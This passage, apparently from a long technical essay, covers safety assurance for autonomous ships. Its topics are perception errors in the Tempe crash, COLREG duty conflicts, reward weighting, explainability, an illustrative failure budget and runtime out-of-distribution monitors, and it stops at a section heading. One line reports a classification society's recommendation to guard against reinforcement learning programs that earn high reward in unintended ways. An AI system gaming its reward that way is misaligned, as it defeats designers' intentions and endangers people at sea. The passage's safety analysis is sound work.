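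The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched between these labels several times. Whenever the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. As a result, it sometimes treated her as stationary and sometimes as moving along the lane instead of across it. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a built-in one-second delay, meant to prevent needless braking after false alarms, used up most of the remaining time.

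The board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone as the probable cause, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The case is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the software would have been under proper supervision, but good evidence about how the parts of such a system interact. Engineers had deliberately written the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, and it did harm because the software kept changing its label for her.

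A ship's tracker with the same rule would lose a tug's course whenever the camera network relabelled the tug as a "fishing boat". Designers can easily prevent this by making the tracker keep an object's past positions when its label changes, but they have to anticipate the problem.

### Three ships and two duties

Ordinary ships can also create difficult situations. Three are enough to produce the conflict that Müller and colleagues left unsolved, in which a ship must hold course and speed for an overtaking ship but give way to a crossing one. Suppose the cargo ship is heading north at 10 knots. A container ship is overtaking it at 18 knots and will pass 0.3 nautical miles off its starboard side in six minutes. A tanker is 2.8 nautical miles away, 45 degrees off the starboard bow, heading west at 10 knots. If no ship changes course or speed, the tanker and the cargo ship will collide in 12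 minutes.

*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) opens with the same conflict. According to the paper, COLREG puts avoiding a collision above strict compliance with its other rules, so the cargo ship cannot just carry on. But COLREG does not rank the duty to give way against the duty to hold course. At least three responses remain. The distances below assume that each change takes effect immediately and that the other two ships keep their course and speed.

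| Response | Closest to container ship (nautical miles) | Closest to tanker (nautical miles) | Delay (minutes) | Points lost at 2 per minute of delay | Points lost at 4 per minute of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 40° to starboard now | 0.17 | 0.97 | 4 | 41 | 49 |
| Slow to 5 knots now | 0.30 | 0.89 | 7 | 34 | 48 |
| Wait 8 minutes, then turn 40° to starboard | 0.30 | 0.32 | 1 | 40 | 42 |

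If the cargo ship turns now, it breaks its duty to hold course and crosses the container ship's bow. If it slows down, it breaks its duty to hold speed. If it waits, the container ship can draw ahead first, but COLREG also requires early action to avoid the tanker, without defining "early" in minutes or miles. Many officers would probably turn at once, since the container ship must keep clear of the ship it is overtaking. Many existing programs also put giving way first, according to Lercher and colleagues, but the programs' developers chose this priority and COLREG does not require it.

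A learned program settles the conflict according to its reward. Suppose it loses one point for each 0.01 nautical miles by which its distance from another ship falls below 0.5, and two points for each minute of delay. Slowing down then loses the fewest points. If the designer raises the penalty for delay to four points a minute to improve punctuality, waiting becomes the best choice, and the ship passes the tanker at 0.32 nautical miles instead of 0.89. Turning immediately is not the best choice under either penalty. The designer may never have considered this encounter when changing the penalty.

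A person can check the sums in this example, but a trained network does not store them as a list and may not have learned the reward's trade-offs exactly. Lercher and colleagues object to combining all objectives into one number because changing a single weight can alter the behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee or audit.

Their alternative ranks avoiding collisions above both duties and, like COLREG, leaves the duties themselves unranked. It searches for combinations of tracks in which no ship could do better under this ranking by changing only its own track. Lercher and colleagues tried this on a triangle of three ships, each of which had to give way to one neighbour and hold course for the other. They found 102 such combinations. When they added a preference for short routes to each ship's goal, 17 remained. Giving two of the ships opposite rankings of the two duties then reduced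 the number to six.

The law permits many outcomes, but the ships must all follow the same one. If each ship followed a different outcome from the list of 102, the resulting combination might not be on the list. In the simulations, the ships avoid this by exchanging proposals and committing to complete tracks before the encounter begins, but the skipper of a fishing boat could not take part in such an exchange.

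Even courts disagree about conflicting duties. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The narrow channel rule and the crossing rule collide* discusses a collision between two ships in which the crossing rule appeared to conflict with the rule for narrow channels. The judges had years to consider this single encounter, but the UK Supreme Court overturned the trial judge's answer after the Court of Appeal in England had upheld it.

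### What the officer on the other bridge sees

A manoeuvre can keep a ship at a safe distance from everything around it and still mislead the people watching. *Your friendly and communicative MASS*, a concept paper, warns that if software can project a situation further ahead than a human can, its manoeuvres may seem counterintuitive to other mariners. Suppose the cargo ship turns slightly to port to avoid a ferry that its software predicts it will meet in 25 minutes. The skipper of a nearby trawler, who has not noticed the ferry, assumes that the turn is meant for the trawler and changes course, which creates an encounter that the software had not predicted.

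Misreadings of this kind have contributed to collisions between crewed ships. *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death* (Bozzi, 2024) describes how the *MSC Apollo* and the *FMG Sydney* collided near Tianjin, China, in August 2020. The *Apollo*, which had to keep clear, turned to port in four small steps, and the *Sydney* turned to starboard in response. The *Apollo*'s officers saw the *Sydney*'s bearing change and concluded that it intended to pass behind them. Radio contact did not clear up the confusion. When a third ship told the *Apollo* to turn to starboard, the *Apollo*'s officers thought the two ships would pass starboard to starboard, but the third ship wanted to pass port to port.

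There is little evidence on how officers react to an autonomous ship. In a master's thesis, Baldvinsson (2025) put seven experienced navigators in a realistic simulator with a vessel that departed from normal practice. All seven thought it was breaking the rules, and they generally had little trust in it. This shows how much unexpected behaviour can unsettle officers, but not how often an autonomous ship would behave that way.

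The Engineer's *New algorithms help autonomous vessels avoid collisions at sea* reports a more favourable result from a project by Rolls-Royce and its partners. They connected several bridge simulators and found that the navigation software could follow COLREG even when officers on the crewed ships interpreted the rules differently. The finding concerns only compliance, so the officers may still have found the software confusing. *MASS, COLREG, and technologies* (2024) describes another set of simulator trials, in which the main difficulty in developing the software was that COLREG is subjective and seafarers avoid collisions in many different ways.

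Sea trials may not show how an autonomous ship will fare around crews who aren't expecting it. In March 2019, an autonomous crew boat went through 11 scenarios on the North Sea with a training ship and an emergency towing vessel, according to The Maritime Executive's *Autonomous Collision Avoidance Tested Using Damen Crew Boat*. Crews in a planned trial know which ship is autonomous and are ready for it to do something odd, but a trawler skipper who meets one at night may not be.

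*2-Level Reinforcement Learning for Ships on Inland Waterways* (2023) mentions that an autonomous ship could broadcast its intended track. This would help only vessels equipped to receive the broadcast, and only if the ship kept to its plan. Some planners recalculate every few seconds, so the plan could change before anyone had read it.

### Explanations and the MASS Code

If nobody can foresee what a network will do, the software could at least explain its decisions. In the Code's chapter on software, IMO asks that software be "transparent and explainable" for all decision-making processes throughout its operational life. Relevant personnel should appropriately understand the technology and how its makers developed it. Operators should also be able to interpret the system's output and check its accuracy at any time. The chapter sets no test for whether an explanation is good enough. A manufacturer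 could meet part of the request by documenting its data and methods well, but an officer could not learn from that documentation why the ship is turning now.

Current methods do this best for software that is already easy to understand. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that compares a planned manoeuvre with alternatives. The planner scores each possible track by adding up seven penalties, including those for collision risk, breaches of COLREG and deviation from the planned course. The display then identifies the penalty that the chosen track reduces most compared with the alternative. Suppose a starboard turn has penalties of 5 for risk and 12 for deviation, and the original course has penalties of 60 and 0. The risk penalty falls most, so the display reports how close the other ship would come on each track. It does this before the ship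 turns, by running the planner on a simulation of the next stretch of the voyage.

Four experienced officers each tried the display in four simulated encounters. Their responses suggest that the explanations helped them understand the system's aims, especially with several vessels nearby, but could also add to their workload. The test was small, and the simulated system knew the other vessels' exact positions. More importantly, people had written the planner's cost function. The explanation is faithful because it uses the same seven costs as the planner, and a learned network has no such list of costs.

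A common way to explain a network's output is to estimate how much each input contributed to it. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) examines a weakness of this method, citing evidence that equally accurate models can produce significantly different explanations. For example, the two tow networks both correctly recognise a tug with a short cable, but one relies mainly on the towing signals and the other on the nearby barge.

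An officer who sees only one of these explanations cannot tell that a retrained network might produce a different one. Developers can compare the explanations to learn which clue each network depends on before either is used in an encounter with a long cable. Explanations may therefore be more useful during development than during an encounter.

An explanation can accurately describe the system's reasoning and still contain a wrong label. If the system mistook the diver's flag for a buoy, a display might show that the ship will pass a buoy at a safe distance of 50 metres. This would prevent an accident only if someone compared the word "buoy" with the camera picture and recognised the flag.

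### Are human navigators more predictable?

Supporters of autonomous ships can reply that human officers surprise each other too. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of COLREG were the largest contributing factor. *Human-MASS Interaction in Decision-Making for Safety and Efficiency* (Song, 2025) cites the European Maritime Safety Agency's finding that human error contributed to 83.5% of collision-related events.

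Officers may also depart from rules they know well. The Nautical Institute's *Why do ships ‘zig’ when they should have ‘zagged’?* describes an exercise in which some officers turned to port in breach of COLREG. In a test afterwards, every participant correctly answered all the questions about the actions of give-way and stand-on vessels. Those who had turned to port still thought their first action had been appropriate.

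This is good evidence that human navigators set a low standard for predictability, but it does not show that software would be better. People steer nearly all ships, so they contribute to most collisions, and accident records do not count the collisions they prevent. Vasanthan and colleagues note that human behaviour is hard to measure, which makes it difficult to set a baseline for comparison.

How errors are spread across ships matters as well as their number. Officers differ, so when one misjudges an unusual encounter, another may handle it correctly. A thousand ships with the same network would tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. On the other hand, the developer could correct that mistake on every ship with one update. Mariners who often met the software might also learn how it usually behaves, although the next update could change that behaviour without any visible change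 to the ship.

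## Setting the tolerable failure rate for a voyage

Nobody can foresee everything a learned system will do, so its designer has to assume that some decisions will be wrong and work out how many the ship can withstand. The designer usually describes the operation first, then fixes its limits, lists the hazards, chooses a tolerable risk, divides it among the ship's functions and protective layers, and finally records who approved the result. Most designers repeat these steps, because they have to tighten the limits or change the design if the risk turns out too high.

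### Describing the operation and fixing its limits

The first document is the concept of operations, which describes what the ship does and how people and software share the work. IMO's MASS Code makes it the basis for every step of the approval. For the cargo ship in the earlier examples, it might state that software navigates in open water, an officer in a remote operations centre supervises, and people on board take over near port.

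The limits should be conditions that the ship can check. In its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), the French classification society Bureau Veritas gives sample limits for an autonomous navigation system, including visibility above two nautical miles, at least 90% data coverage from the sensors, no extreme weather within 200 nautical miles and a live connection to shore. These limits would not rule out meeting the diver's flag, but a designer can add others that serve as proxies for rare objects, such as keeping the software's routes a mile away from charted dive sites.

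IMO wants each system's design domain to follow from the risk assessment, but the assessment has to take the ship's operational envelope into account, so neither can be finished first. One solution is to start ships with little autonomy, in a well-defined envelope and with strong outside safeguards, and relax these constraints as evidence accumulates, as Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) recommend in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*.

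### Listing the hazards with STPA and RBAT

IMO asks for a risk assessment that covers random, systematic and systemic hazards as well as familiar ones such as fire and cyber incidents. The opening paragraph of its risk assessment chapter lists risks to people on board, the environment and the ship, which leaves out a diver in the water. Other chapters mention human life in general and other ships, so a designer should still include risks to the diver.

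A footnote to the same chapter refers to several methods without ranking them. One is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as a death or a collision, and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. In this case, a remote operator supervises the navigation software, the software commands the autopilot, and the autopilot moves the rudder. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why these unsafe situations might occur.

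Holding course, for instance, is unsafe if a diver is within 100 metres of the track. The software might still hold course because the camera network has labelled the diver's flag a buoy. The analyst can identify this scenario without assuming that anything is broken, which is STPA's main advantage for learned software. The analyst then sets a constraint that the ship must not pass within 100 metres of a diver's flag.

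But the constraint doesn't specify how often the network has to recognise a flag, from what distance, or which tests would demonstrate this. Barker and colleagues argue that STPA often provides no way to turn its findings into verifiable requirements. They propose using ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on artificial intelligence in safety functions, to do this. In their example of a collision avoidance system, the developer specifies which objects, weather and regions the training data must cover, and has independent people check the labels. An approver can verify all this, but it will help the diver only if the specified objects include flags.

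The footnote also refers to the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). EMSA, the European Maritime Safety Agency, had the Norwegian classification society DNV develop it between 2020 and 2024 to help governments assess early designs. Rajabally and Wylie, in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, describe its five parts. In the first, the analyst divides the voyage into control actions and notes who performs and who supervises each one. In the second, the analyst uses prompts such as "too early" to identify unsafe conditions and rates the worst foreseeable outcome of each if nothing intervenes. In the third, the analyst lists the measures that could still prevent the accident and ranks their effectiveness. The analyst then combines the ratings into a risk level in the fourth part and looks for ways to lower it in the fifth.

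A conventional risk matrix combines severity with likelihood, but RBAT does not rate how often the system fails. Rajabally and Wylie see this as a strength, because failure rates are much harder to quantify for software than for hardware. It also avoids underestimating the risk when a learned system's errors are concentrated in rare situations. Suppose a network mislabels 1% of all objects but nearly all divers' flags, which it never learned, and 1 encounter in 10,000 involves a diver. Dangerous errors then occur in close to 1 encounter in 10,000. Multiplying the overall error rate by the frequency of divers would give one in a million, which is a hundred times too low. RBAT's user takes the failure as given and rates how often the ship is exposed to conditions in which it would matter, which leads to the higher figure.

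RBAT is weaker at prompting the analyst to think of the diver in the first place. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) defines causal factors as belonging to the system under control and treats conditions in the environment separately, as "enabling conditions". This division suits a radar failure in which a corroded connector is the cause and fog makes the failure dangerous. The flag, however, both causes the error and makes it dangerous, so an analyst who searches the system for a cause will find no faulty component.

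*RBAT Part 3 Final Report* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024) counts a protective measure as mitigation only if neither the initiating event nor any earlier measure can impair it. A second copy of the camera network would not qualify. However, analysts using the tool rate effectiveness in words, from low to extremely high. These ratings can reveal a missing layer of protection, but deciding whether a monitor that misses one error in ten is good enough requires a number for the tolerable risk.

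### Choosing a yardstick for tolerable risk

The MASS Code does not set a tolerable failure rate for a voyage. IMO's basic principle is that the ship should have the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". The company seeking approval has to agree the detailed criteria with the Administration, the government whose flag the ship flies. IMO defines intolerable risk as a level that is neither negligible nor tolerable, but it doesn't define "tolerable" or give a figure. Two governments could therefore judge the same ship differently.

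Historical casualty rates are the most direct way to put a number on the principle. If 20,000 comparable ships had 40 serious collisions in a year, for example, the rate would be 0.002 per ship per year. Deciding which ships are comparable is difficult. Software that navigates only on the open ocean should match the rate for crewed ships there. Traffic is light on the open ocean, so a fleet average that includes harbours and straits would make the target too lenient. The average also includes old and badly run ships, and someone has to decide whether a new ship should match the whole fleet or only well-run modern ships.

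The meaning of "safe" is just as uncertain. Suppose that every ten collisions involving a type of crewed ship cause one death on board and one on another vessel. An uncrewed version that collides twice as often would cause the same number of deaths, but all on other vessels. It would be as safe as the crewed ship if safety is measured by deaths, but only half as safe if it is measured by collisions. Existing risk models may not settle such questions, because they were designed for crewed ships. *Assessing Ship Risk Model Applicability to Marine Autonomous Surface Ships*, by Thieme, Utne and Haugen, takes "at least as safe as conventional ships" as the requirement and examines how far current models of collisions and groundings apply to autonomous ones.

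Many engineers prefer the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, which divides risks into three bands. Operators must not run a risk in the top band, and they can generally accept one in the bottom band. In between, they must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Rajabally and Wylie consider equivalence with human navigators less familiar and more ambiguous than ALARP, but also less demanding. Equivalence lets a designer stop once the ship matches a crewed one, even if ALARP would require another cheap improvement.

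IMO's guidelines for Formal Safety Assessment, a procedure for judging proposed safety rules, give an illustrative maximum tolerable risk of death of 1 in 1,000 per year for a crew member and 1 in 10,000 for a passenger or a member of the public ashore. They also treat a safety measure as cost-effective if it costs less than about US$3 million for each death it prevents. These criteria suit decisions about whole classes of ships, but they do not specify how often a camera network may be wrong.

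IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, applies closer to the level of individual components. Each of its four safety integrity levels has a maximum rate of dangerous failures and a set of development methods, which are more rigorous at higher levels. For a function in frequent use, level 1 allows an average of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the limit is ten times lower at each higher level. Rajabally and Wylie object that the standard's makers intended it for simple safety functions and that it does not cover machine learning.

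Barker and colleagues accept that the standard mainly suits software with predictable behaviour. They would still use it to set the targets, and change only the methods of checking whether a learned component meets them. For this they use the three classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469. Class 1 covers software that existing standards can handle. Class 2 covers software for which extra methods can compensate where those standards fall short, such as a camera network that has stopped learning and has radar as a backup. Class 3 covers systems for which no adequate methods exist, such as a program that continues to learn by trial and error at sea. Barker and colleagues advise against relying on a Class 3 system alone for any safety function.

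The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session*, a draft prepared for IMO in 2023, favours RBAT for assessing both safety levels and equivalence. These positions can be combined by using a casualty rate for similar ships in similar waters as the maximum and applying ALARP to reduce the design's rate further. Integrity levels are most useful for conventional parts, such as the circuit that transfers rudder control to a remote operator.

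### An illustrative failure budget

The following example uses invented figures. A cargo ship has 10,000 encounters a year, about 27 a day. The Administration accepts 0.002 collisions a year, a figure taken from the casualty rate above. The designer allots half of this to exceptional situations and the other half to ordinary encounters and equipment faults. The target for exceptional situations is 0.001 collisions a year, or one in a thousand years.

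Of the 10,000 encounters, 10 are exceptional, and the navigation system mishandles 30% of those 10. A runtime monitor, software that checks whether the system is still reliable, should notice the error and trigger the fallback, which might be stopping the ship or handing control to a person. The monitor misses 10% of the errors. When it does catch one, the fallback fails 2% of the time. An uncorrected error leads to a collision only 1% of the time, because the other vessel usually gets out of the way or the two ships miss each other by luck.

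Let m be the share of errors the monitor misses and f the share of alerted cases in which the fallback fails. The expected number of collisions per year is

10 × 0.3 × 0.01 × [m + (1 − m) × f].

The first three numbers give 0.03, the rate with no protection. With m = 0.1 and f = 0.02, the bracket is 0.118 and the result is about 0.0035 collisions a year, over three times the target.

To meet the target, the bracketed term has to fall to 0.033, so the monitor may miss at most about 1.4% of errors. Of the budget of 0.001 collisions, roughly 0.0004 then come from errors the monitor misses and 0.0006 from failed fallbacks. Improving the monitor alone cannot bring the total below about 0.0006, because some fallbacks would still fail.

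The inputs vary widely in quality. A company can count encounters in its logs, estimate the number of exceptional ones with the Good-Turing method, within the limits described earlier, and time fallbacks in drills. The 30% and the monitor's 10% are guesses, because developers can only test the kinds of exceptional situation they have thought of. The 1% is also uncertain, and probably too low for some cases, such as a diver under the surface who, unlike another ship, cannot avoid a collision after the software makes a mistake. The table changes one input at a time.

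| Change | Collisions per year if the monitor misses 10% | Most the monitor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0035 | 1.4% |
| 5 exceptional encounters a year | 0.0018 | 4.8% |
| 20 exceptional encounters a year | 0.0071 | Target out of reach |
| System mishandles 10% | 0.0012 | 8.2% |
| 0.3% of uncorrected errors end in collision | 0.0011 | 9.3% |
| 3% of uncorrected errors end in collision | 0.0106 | Target out of reach |
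| Fallback fails in 1% of alerted cases | 0.0033 | 2.4% |
| Fallback fails in 5% of alerted cases | 0.0044 | Target out of reach |

"Out of reach" means that even a perfect monitor would not be enough. This happens if exceptional encounters are only twice as common as estimated, and an estimate of something so rare could easily be wrong by that much. A manufacturer therefore could not safely use the 1.4% as a specification. The example is more useful for showing which guesses matter. At the starting values, halving the fallback's failures barely changes the total, because most of the remaining collisions come from errors that the monitor fails to detect.

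Ordinary encounters matter too. If the system mishandled 1 in 1,000 of them, it would make about ten errors a year, over three times as many as in exceptional situations. If the monitor misses 1.4% of errors and the fallback is the same, the other half of the budget allows about three errors a year in ordinary encounters, or 1 in every 3,300. This leaves no allowance for equipment faults.

The target for this ship allows the monitor and fallback together to leave one error uncorrected every ten years, or 87,600 hours. This is slightly less strict than safety integrity level 1, the lowest in IEC 61508. The target is therefore modest by the standards of industrial safety systems, but it is hard to show that a learned system meets it.

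The limit used in Formal Safety Assessment is easier for the ship to meet. If each crew member has a 10% chance of dying if the ship collides, the annual risk to each of them is about 1 in 2,800, even with the monitor that misses 10%. This is within the illustrative limit of 1 in 1,000. However, that limit applies to the combined risk from every danger of the job, and it doesn't cover people on other vessels.

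### Ways to bring the risk down

Narrower operating limits reduce the number of exceptional encounters. If the designer can exclude the waters where half of them occur, the rate falls from 0.0035 to 0.0018, and the designer does not need to know what the network would have done there. But the ship still has to cross those waters, so the total must also include the mistakes of the people who take over.

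Lower speed gives everyone more time to respond. A stationary object three nautical miles ahead is 13 minutes away at 14 knots and 18 minutes away at 10 knots, and the slower ship hits with about half the energy. But the voyage also takes 40% longer, so more vessels cross the ship's path. If encounters rise by 40% and the extra time to respond halves the fallback's failure rate, the expected number of collisions rises to 0.0046, because a readier fallback doesn't help when an error goes undetected. It drops to 0.0023 only if the lower speed also halves the chance that an uncorrected error ends in a collision. Slowing down where trouble is likely is probably better than slowing down for the whole voyage.

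Improving the model so that it mishandles 10% of exceptional encounters instead of 30% lowers the rate to 0.0012, which is almost enough. This is also the hardest improvement to achieve, because rare cases contribute so little to training, and the hardest to confirm. The remaining errors may be the hardest for a monitor to notice, which would raise its miss rate above 10%.

In theory, extra layers look the most effective. Two monitors that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their misses were unrelated, which would bring the rate to 0.0009, just inside the target. If preventing a death is valued at US$3 million and each collision causes one death, the second monitor would be worth about US$200,000 over a ship's 25-year life. ALARP could justify spending more, because it requires a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

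This calculation assumes, however, that the two monitors fail independently. If the second monitor catches only half of what the first one misses, the rate is 0.0021. The second monitor has to catch about 87% of those cases to meet the target, which is unlikely if both were trained on similar images. IMO asks for the number of independent layers to be proportional to the risk, and for designers to consider foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once. For learned software, one such event is meeting an object missing from every system's training data.

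The designer can also make the monitor more sensitive, so that it misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. Several moderate changes are often more realistic than one large one. If the ship has 5 exceptional encounters instead of 10, the system mishandles 20% of them instead of 30%, and the monitor misses 5% of the errors, the failure rate is 0.0007. None of these changes alone would meet the target.

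### What classification societies ask for

Bureau Veritas asks developers to list the causes, consequences and protective layers for every hazard of a machine learning system, and to rate each hazard's severity "if possible". It does not ask them to rate likelihood. The recommended layers include alerts, fallback plans, backups, operator training and a means for operators to halt or override the system at any time. For reinforcement learning, it also recommends automatic cut-offs and safeguards against programs that earn a high reward in ways the designer did not intend. Developers who leave out a layer should document the reason.

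The developer also assesses the model's performance, robustness and confidence, and proposes a minimum score for each. The company that operates the system sets the limits that apply in service. Bureau Veritas may reject these limits, and says that a maximum error rate of 0.3, for instance, might be too high. In its sample report, the model needs an accuracy of at least 0.90 in general and 0.80 on inputs unlike its training data. These figures are only examples.

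A 20% error rate on unfamiliar images can't directly replace the 30% in the worked budget, because it is a rate per image, not per encounter. A camera takes many pictures of an object as the ship approaches, and a network that has never learned a flag may get every one of them wrong. Someone has to work out the rate per encounter for the whole ship, but Bureau Veritas excludes the integration of learned components into larger systems from its guidance. A camera network could therefore meet every recommendation without anyone having worked out how its errors affect the voyage.

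General guidance on autonomous ships varies, as Rajabally and Wylie show by comparing editions from 2017 to 2021. Lloyd's Register set three levels of integrity based on the consequences of a failure for people, but gave no criteria for choosing between them. Bureau Veritas added a frequency score to a severity score and left governments to decide which totals were acceptable. The American Bureau of Shipping assigned a higher risk when the supervisor was ashore or kept watch only occasionally. Only DNV called for a separate analysis of human factors.

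All of these editions predate the MASS Code. *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)*, a position paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), identifies the lack of clear requirements as the main obstacle to autonomous ships. IACS is drafting a recommendation on suitable risk assessment methods.

### Recording who approved what

Under the Code, the Administration approves a preliminary design, reviews the results of tests and simulations, and then gives final approval. The company submits the central record, the "approval basis", early and updates it as the design develops. At the end, the company summarises why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one and states that it has complied with the approval basis.

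The ship carries a safety certificate with an attached record of its operating limits, fallback states and the conditions for entering each fallback state. IMO's form for this record has no entry for a tolerable failure rate or the assumptions behind it. A designer who has calculated a failure budget should therefore include it in the approval basis, with the source of each figure and the name of the person who accepted it.

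IMO wants the relevant part of the risk assessment repeated whenever a change in the initial assumptions or equipment alters the concept of operations, such as when a remote centre takes on a second ship. In the worked budget, that change would put the fallback's 2% in doubt, since an operator busy with one ship may respond late to the other. The company would also have to revise the budget if the ship's logs showed 20 exceptional encounters in the first year instead of 10, but only someone who knew that the approval assumed 10 encounters would notice the need.

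## Detecting at sea that a situation is beyond the system

In the MASS Code, IMO asks that an autonomous system be able to detect whether it is operating within its design domain, and that people receive an alert when a critical system leaves its domain or is about to. Detecting this is easy when the limit is on wind or position. The ship compares its wind gauge reading with the maximum in its documents, and its satellite position with a boundary on the chart. If the limit is 20 metres per second and the wind has risen from 12 to 18 in the past hour, the software can extrapolate and give about 20 minutes' warning.

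No instrument measures whether a scene is unlike the training data. A camera image contains millions of pixel values, and a new image differs from every training image in most of them. Most of these differences are harmless, such as a new pattern of waves, but a white stripe a few pixels wide can distinguish a diver's flag from a buoy. A runtime monitor has to reduce the scene to a number that rises when the differences matter, and someone has to choose the alarm threshold.

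Out-of-distribution detection is the recognition of inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of such methods, uses traffic signs to show how an input can be beyond a model. On a ship, the input might lie outside the design domain, such as an ice floe for a ship approved only for the Mediterranean. It might lie inside the domain but be too rare in the training data, like the diver's flag. Or the data might contain plenty of examples that the network failed to learn from, perhaps because the settings that scored best overall left it poor at recognising sailing boats. Checking wind and position can reveal only the first of these cases.

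### Confidence and disagreement

The monitor that needs the least extra computation uses the percentage the network already outputs with each label, and raises an alarm if the highest percentage is below, say, 80%. This catches images in which two labels score almost equally, such as a distant object that could be a sailing boat or a buoy. It misses the diver's flag because the raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 became 99% for buoy.

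The percentages depend only on the differences between the raw scores, so they hide how high the scores are. A variant called the energy score keeps this information:

S = ln(Σⱼ e^(zⱼ))

Suppose ordinary buoys typically have raw scores of 12, 3 and 1. Their percentage is 99.99%, hardly different from the flag's, but S is 12.0 for the buoys and 6.0 for the flag. An alarm that sounds when S is below 9 would catch the flag, but it would miss the larger, brighter flag that doubled all three raw scores, because its S would also be 12.0. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of five methods for scoring a trained network's uncertainty. None was best on every dataset, but simply using the highest percentage did best overall.

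Another monitor compares several networks that started training from different random weights. If N networks give the scores p₁ to p_N, with an average of p̄, their disagreement is the variance

V = (1/N) Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)².

The two tow-recognition networks described earlier both give a score of 1 for a tug with a short cable, so V is zero. For the tug with a 500-metre cable they give 0.8 and 0.2, so V is 0.09. The disagreement shows that the training data did not determine the answer. But if five networks learned from images without divers' flags, they may all mislabel the flag as a buoy, in which case V will be close to zero.

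Five networks also need about five times as much computation as one. Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several networks by running a single network many times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measuring how much the outputs vary. The repeated runs still take time, and Hodge and colleagues found that few papers on monitors report how long their methods take. Even fewer report the longest possible time, which a ship's designer would need to know.

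*Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) suggests basing approval on this kind of self-assessment. The software would not have to be accurate in every situation if it recognised when its uncertainty was high and a person could then take control. This is attractive because nobody can test every situation, but it makes the ship's safety depend on the monitor. The proposal assumes that uncertainty will be high when an input is far from the training data, and confident errors like the flag violate that assumption. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and dropout insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation, but accept them for verification and for systems with low integrity requirements, which might include the illustrative cargo ship with its modest target.

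### Distance from the training data

A monitor can also measure how far a new image is from the training images. Instead of comparing pixels, it usually compares features, the numbers that a network computes internally before it chooses a label. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies. For two features that vary independently, it is

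D = √[((x₁ − μ₁)/s₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂)/s₂)²],

where μ is a feature's average over the training images with that label and s is its standard deviation.

Suppose the first feature averages 10 for buoys, with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new object has values of 13 and 6. The first value is 1.5 standard deviations from its average and the second is 4, so D is about 4.3. Ordinary distance would give more weight to the first difference because 3 is larger than 2, even though buoys fairly often differ from the average by 3 on the first feature and almost never by 2 on the second.

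This method may catch the diver's flag even when the network's percentage is high, depending on which features the network has learned. Hodge and colleagues describe a "feature gap", in which two objects have different meanings but similar shapes or textures. If the network never needed to learn about diagonal stripes, a diver's flag and a small red buoy may have nearly the same features. Detectors generally do worse on inputs that resemble the training data in this way than on inputs that are completely different from it.

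The method can also raise alarms about differences that don't matter. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Its uncertainty may rise under a black ceiling, although the colour has nothing to do with the obstacles on the floor. An unusual sunset could have the same effect on a ship's navigation system. An ideal detector would ignore features irrelevant to the task, but the review lists this as an open challenge.

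Some changes are too gradual to show up in any one image. Suppose a film of salt on the lens raises the distance score of every image by a fifth of a standard deviation. No single image would look unusual, but the average of 2,500 independent images would clearly show the change. The standard error of that average is one fiftieth of a standard deviation, so it would shift by ten standard errors. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so a real monitor would need more of them.

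### Checks on the ship's motion and between sensors

The ship's motion can also reveal trouble. A mathematical or learned model predicts how the ship will respond to its rudder and propeller, and the monitor compares the prediction with the measured motion. Suppose the model predicts a turn of 0.5 degrees per second for a given rudder angle and the ship turns at only 0.2. If the prediction error normally has a standard deviation of 0.05, this error is six standard deviations. The cause might be a damaged rudder or an unusually strong current. This check would miss the diver's flag, because the flag does not affect how the ship moves.

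The same method can also compare other vessels' actual tracks with their predicted ones. It could detect a trawler's unexpected turn, but only after the turn has begun.

Another check compares sensors with each other. Murray and colleagues consider continuous checks of sensor integrity an important part of the system. Suppose a tanker's AIS broadcast puts it 300 metres from the nearest radar echo. If the position errors of AIS and radar are independent and have standard deviations of 30 and 40 metres, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres. A gap of 300 metres is six standard deviations, which is large enough to justify an alarm.

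This check can catch a false AIS position or a reflection that the camera system reports as an obstacle. It doesn't show which sensor is wrong, because a small wooden boat may also appear on camera without a clear radar echo. It also misses errors in meaning. The camera and the radar correctly agree that the diver's flag is a small stationary object ahead, even if the system doesn't recognise that the flag signals a diver in the water.

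Monitors can also check consistency over time. In the Tempe collision, a monitor that counted how often the car's software changed an object's label could have reported a problem before the software detected the emergency.

### ODDIT, a digital twin that looks a minute ahead

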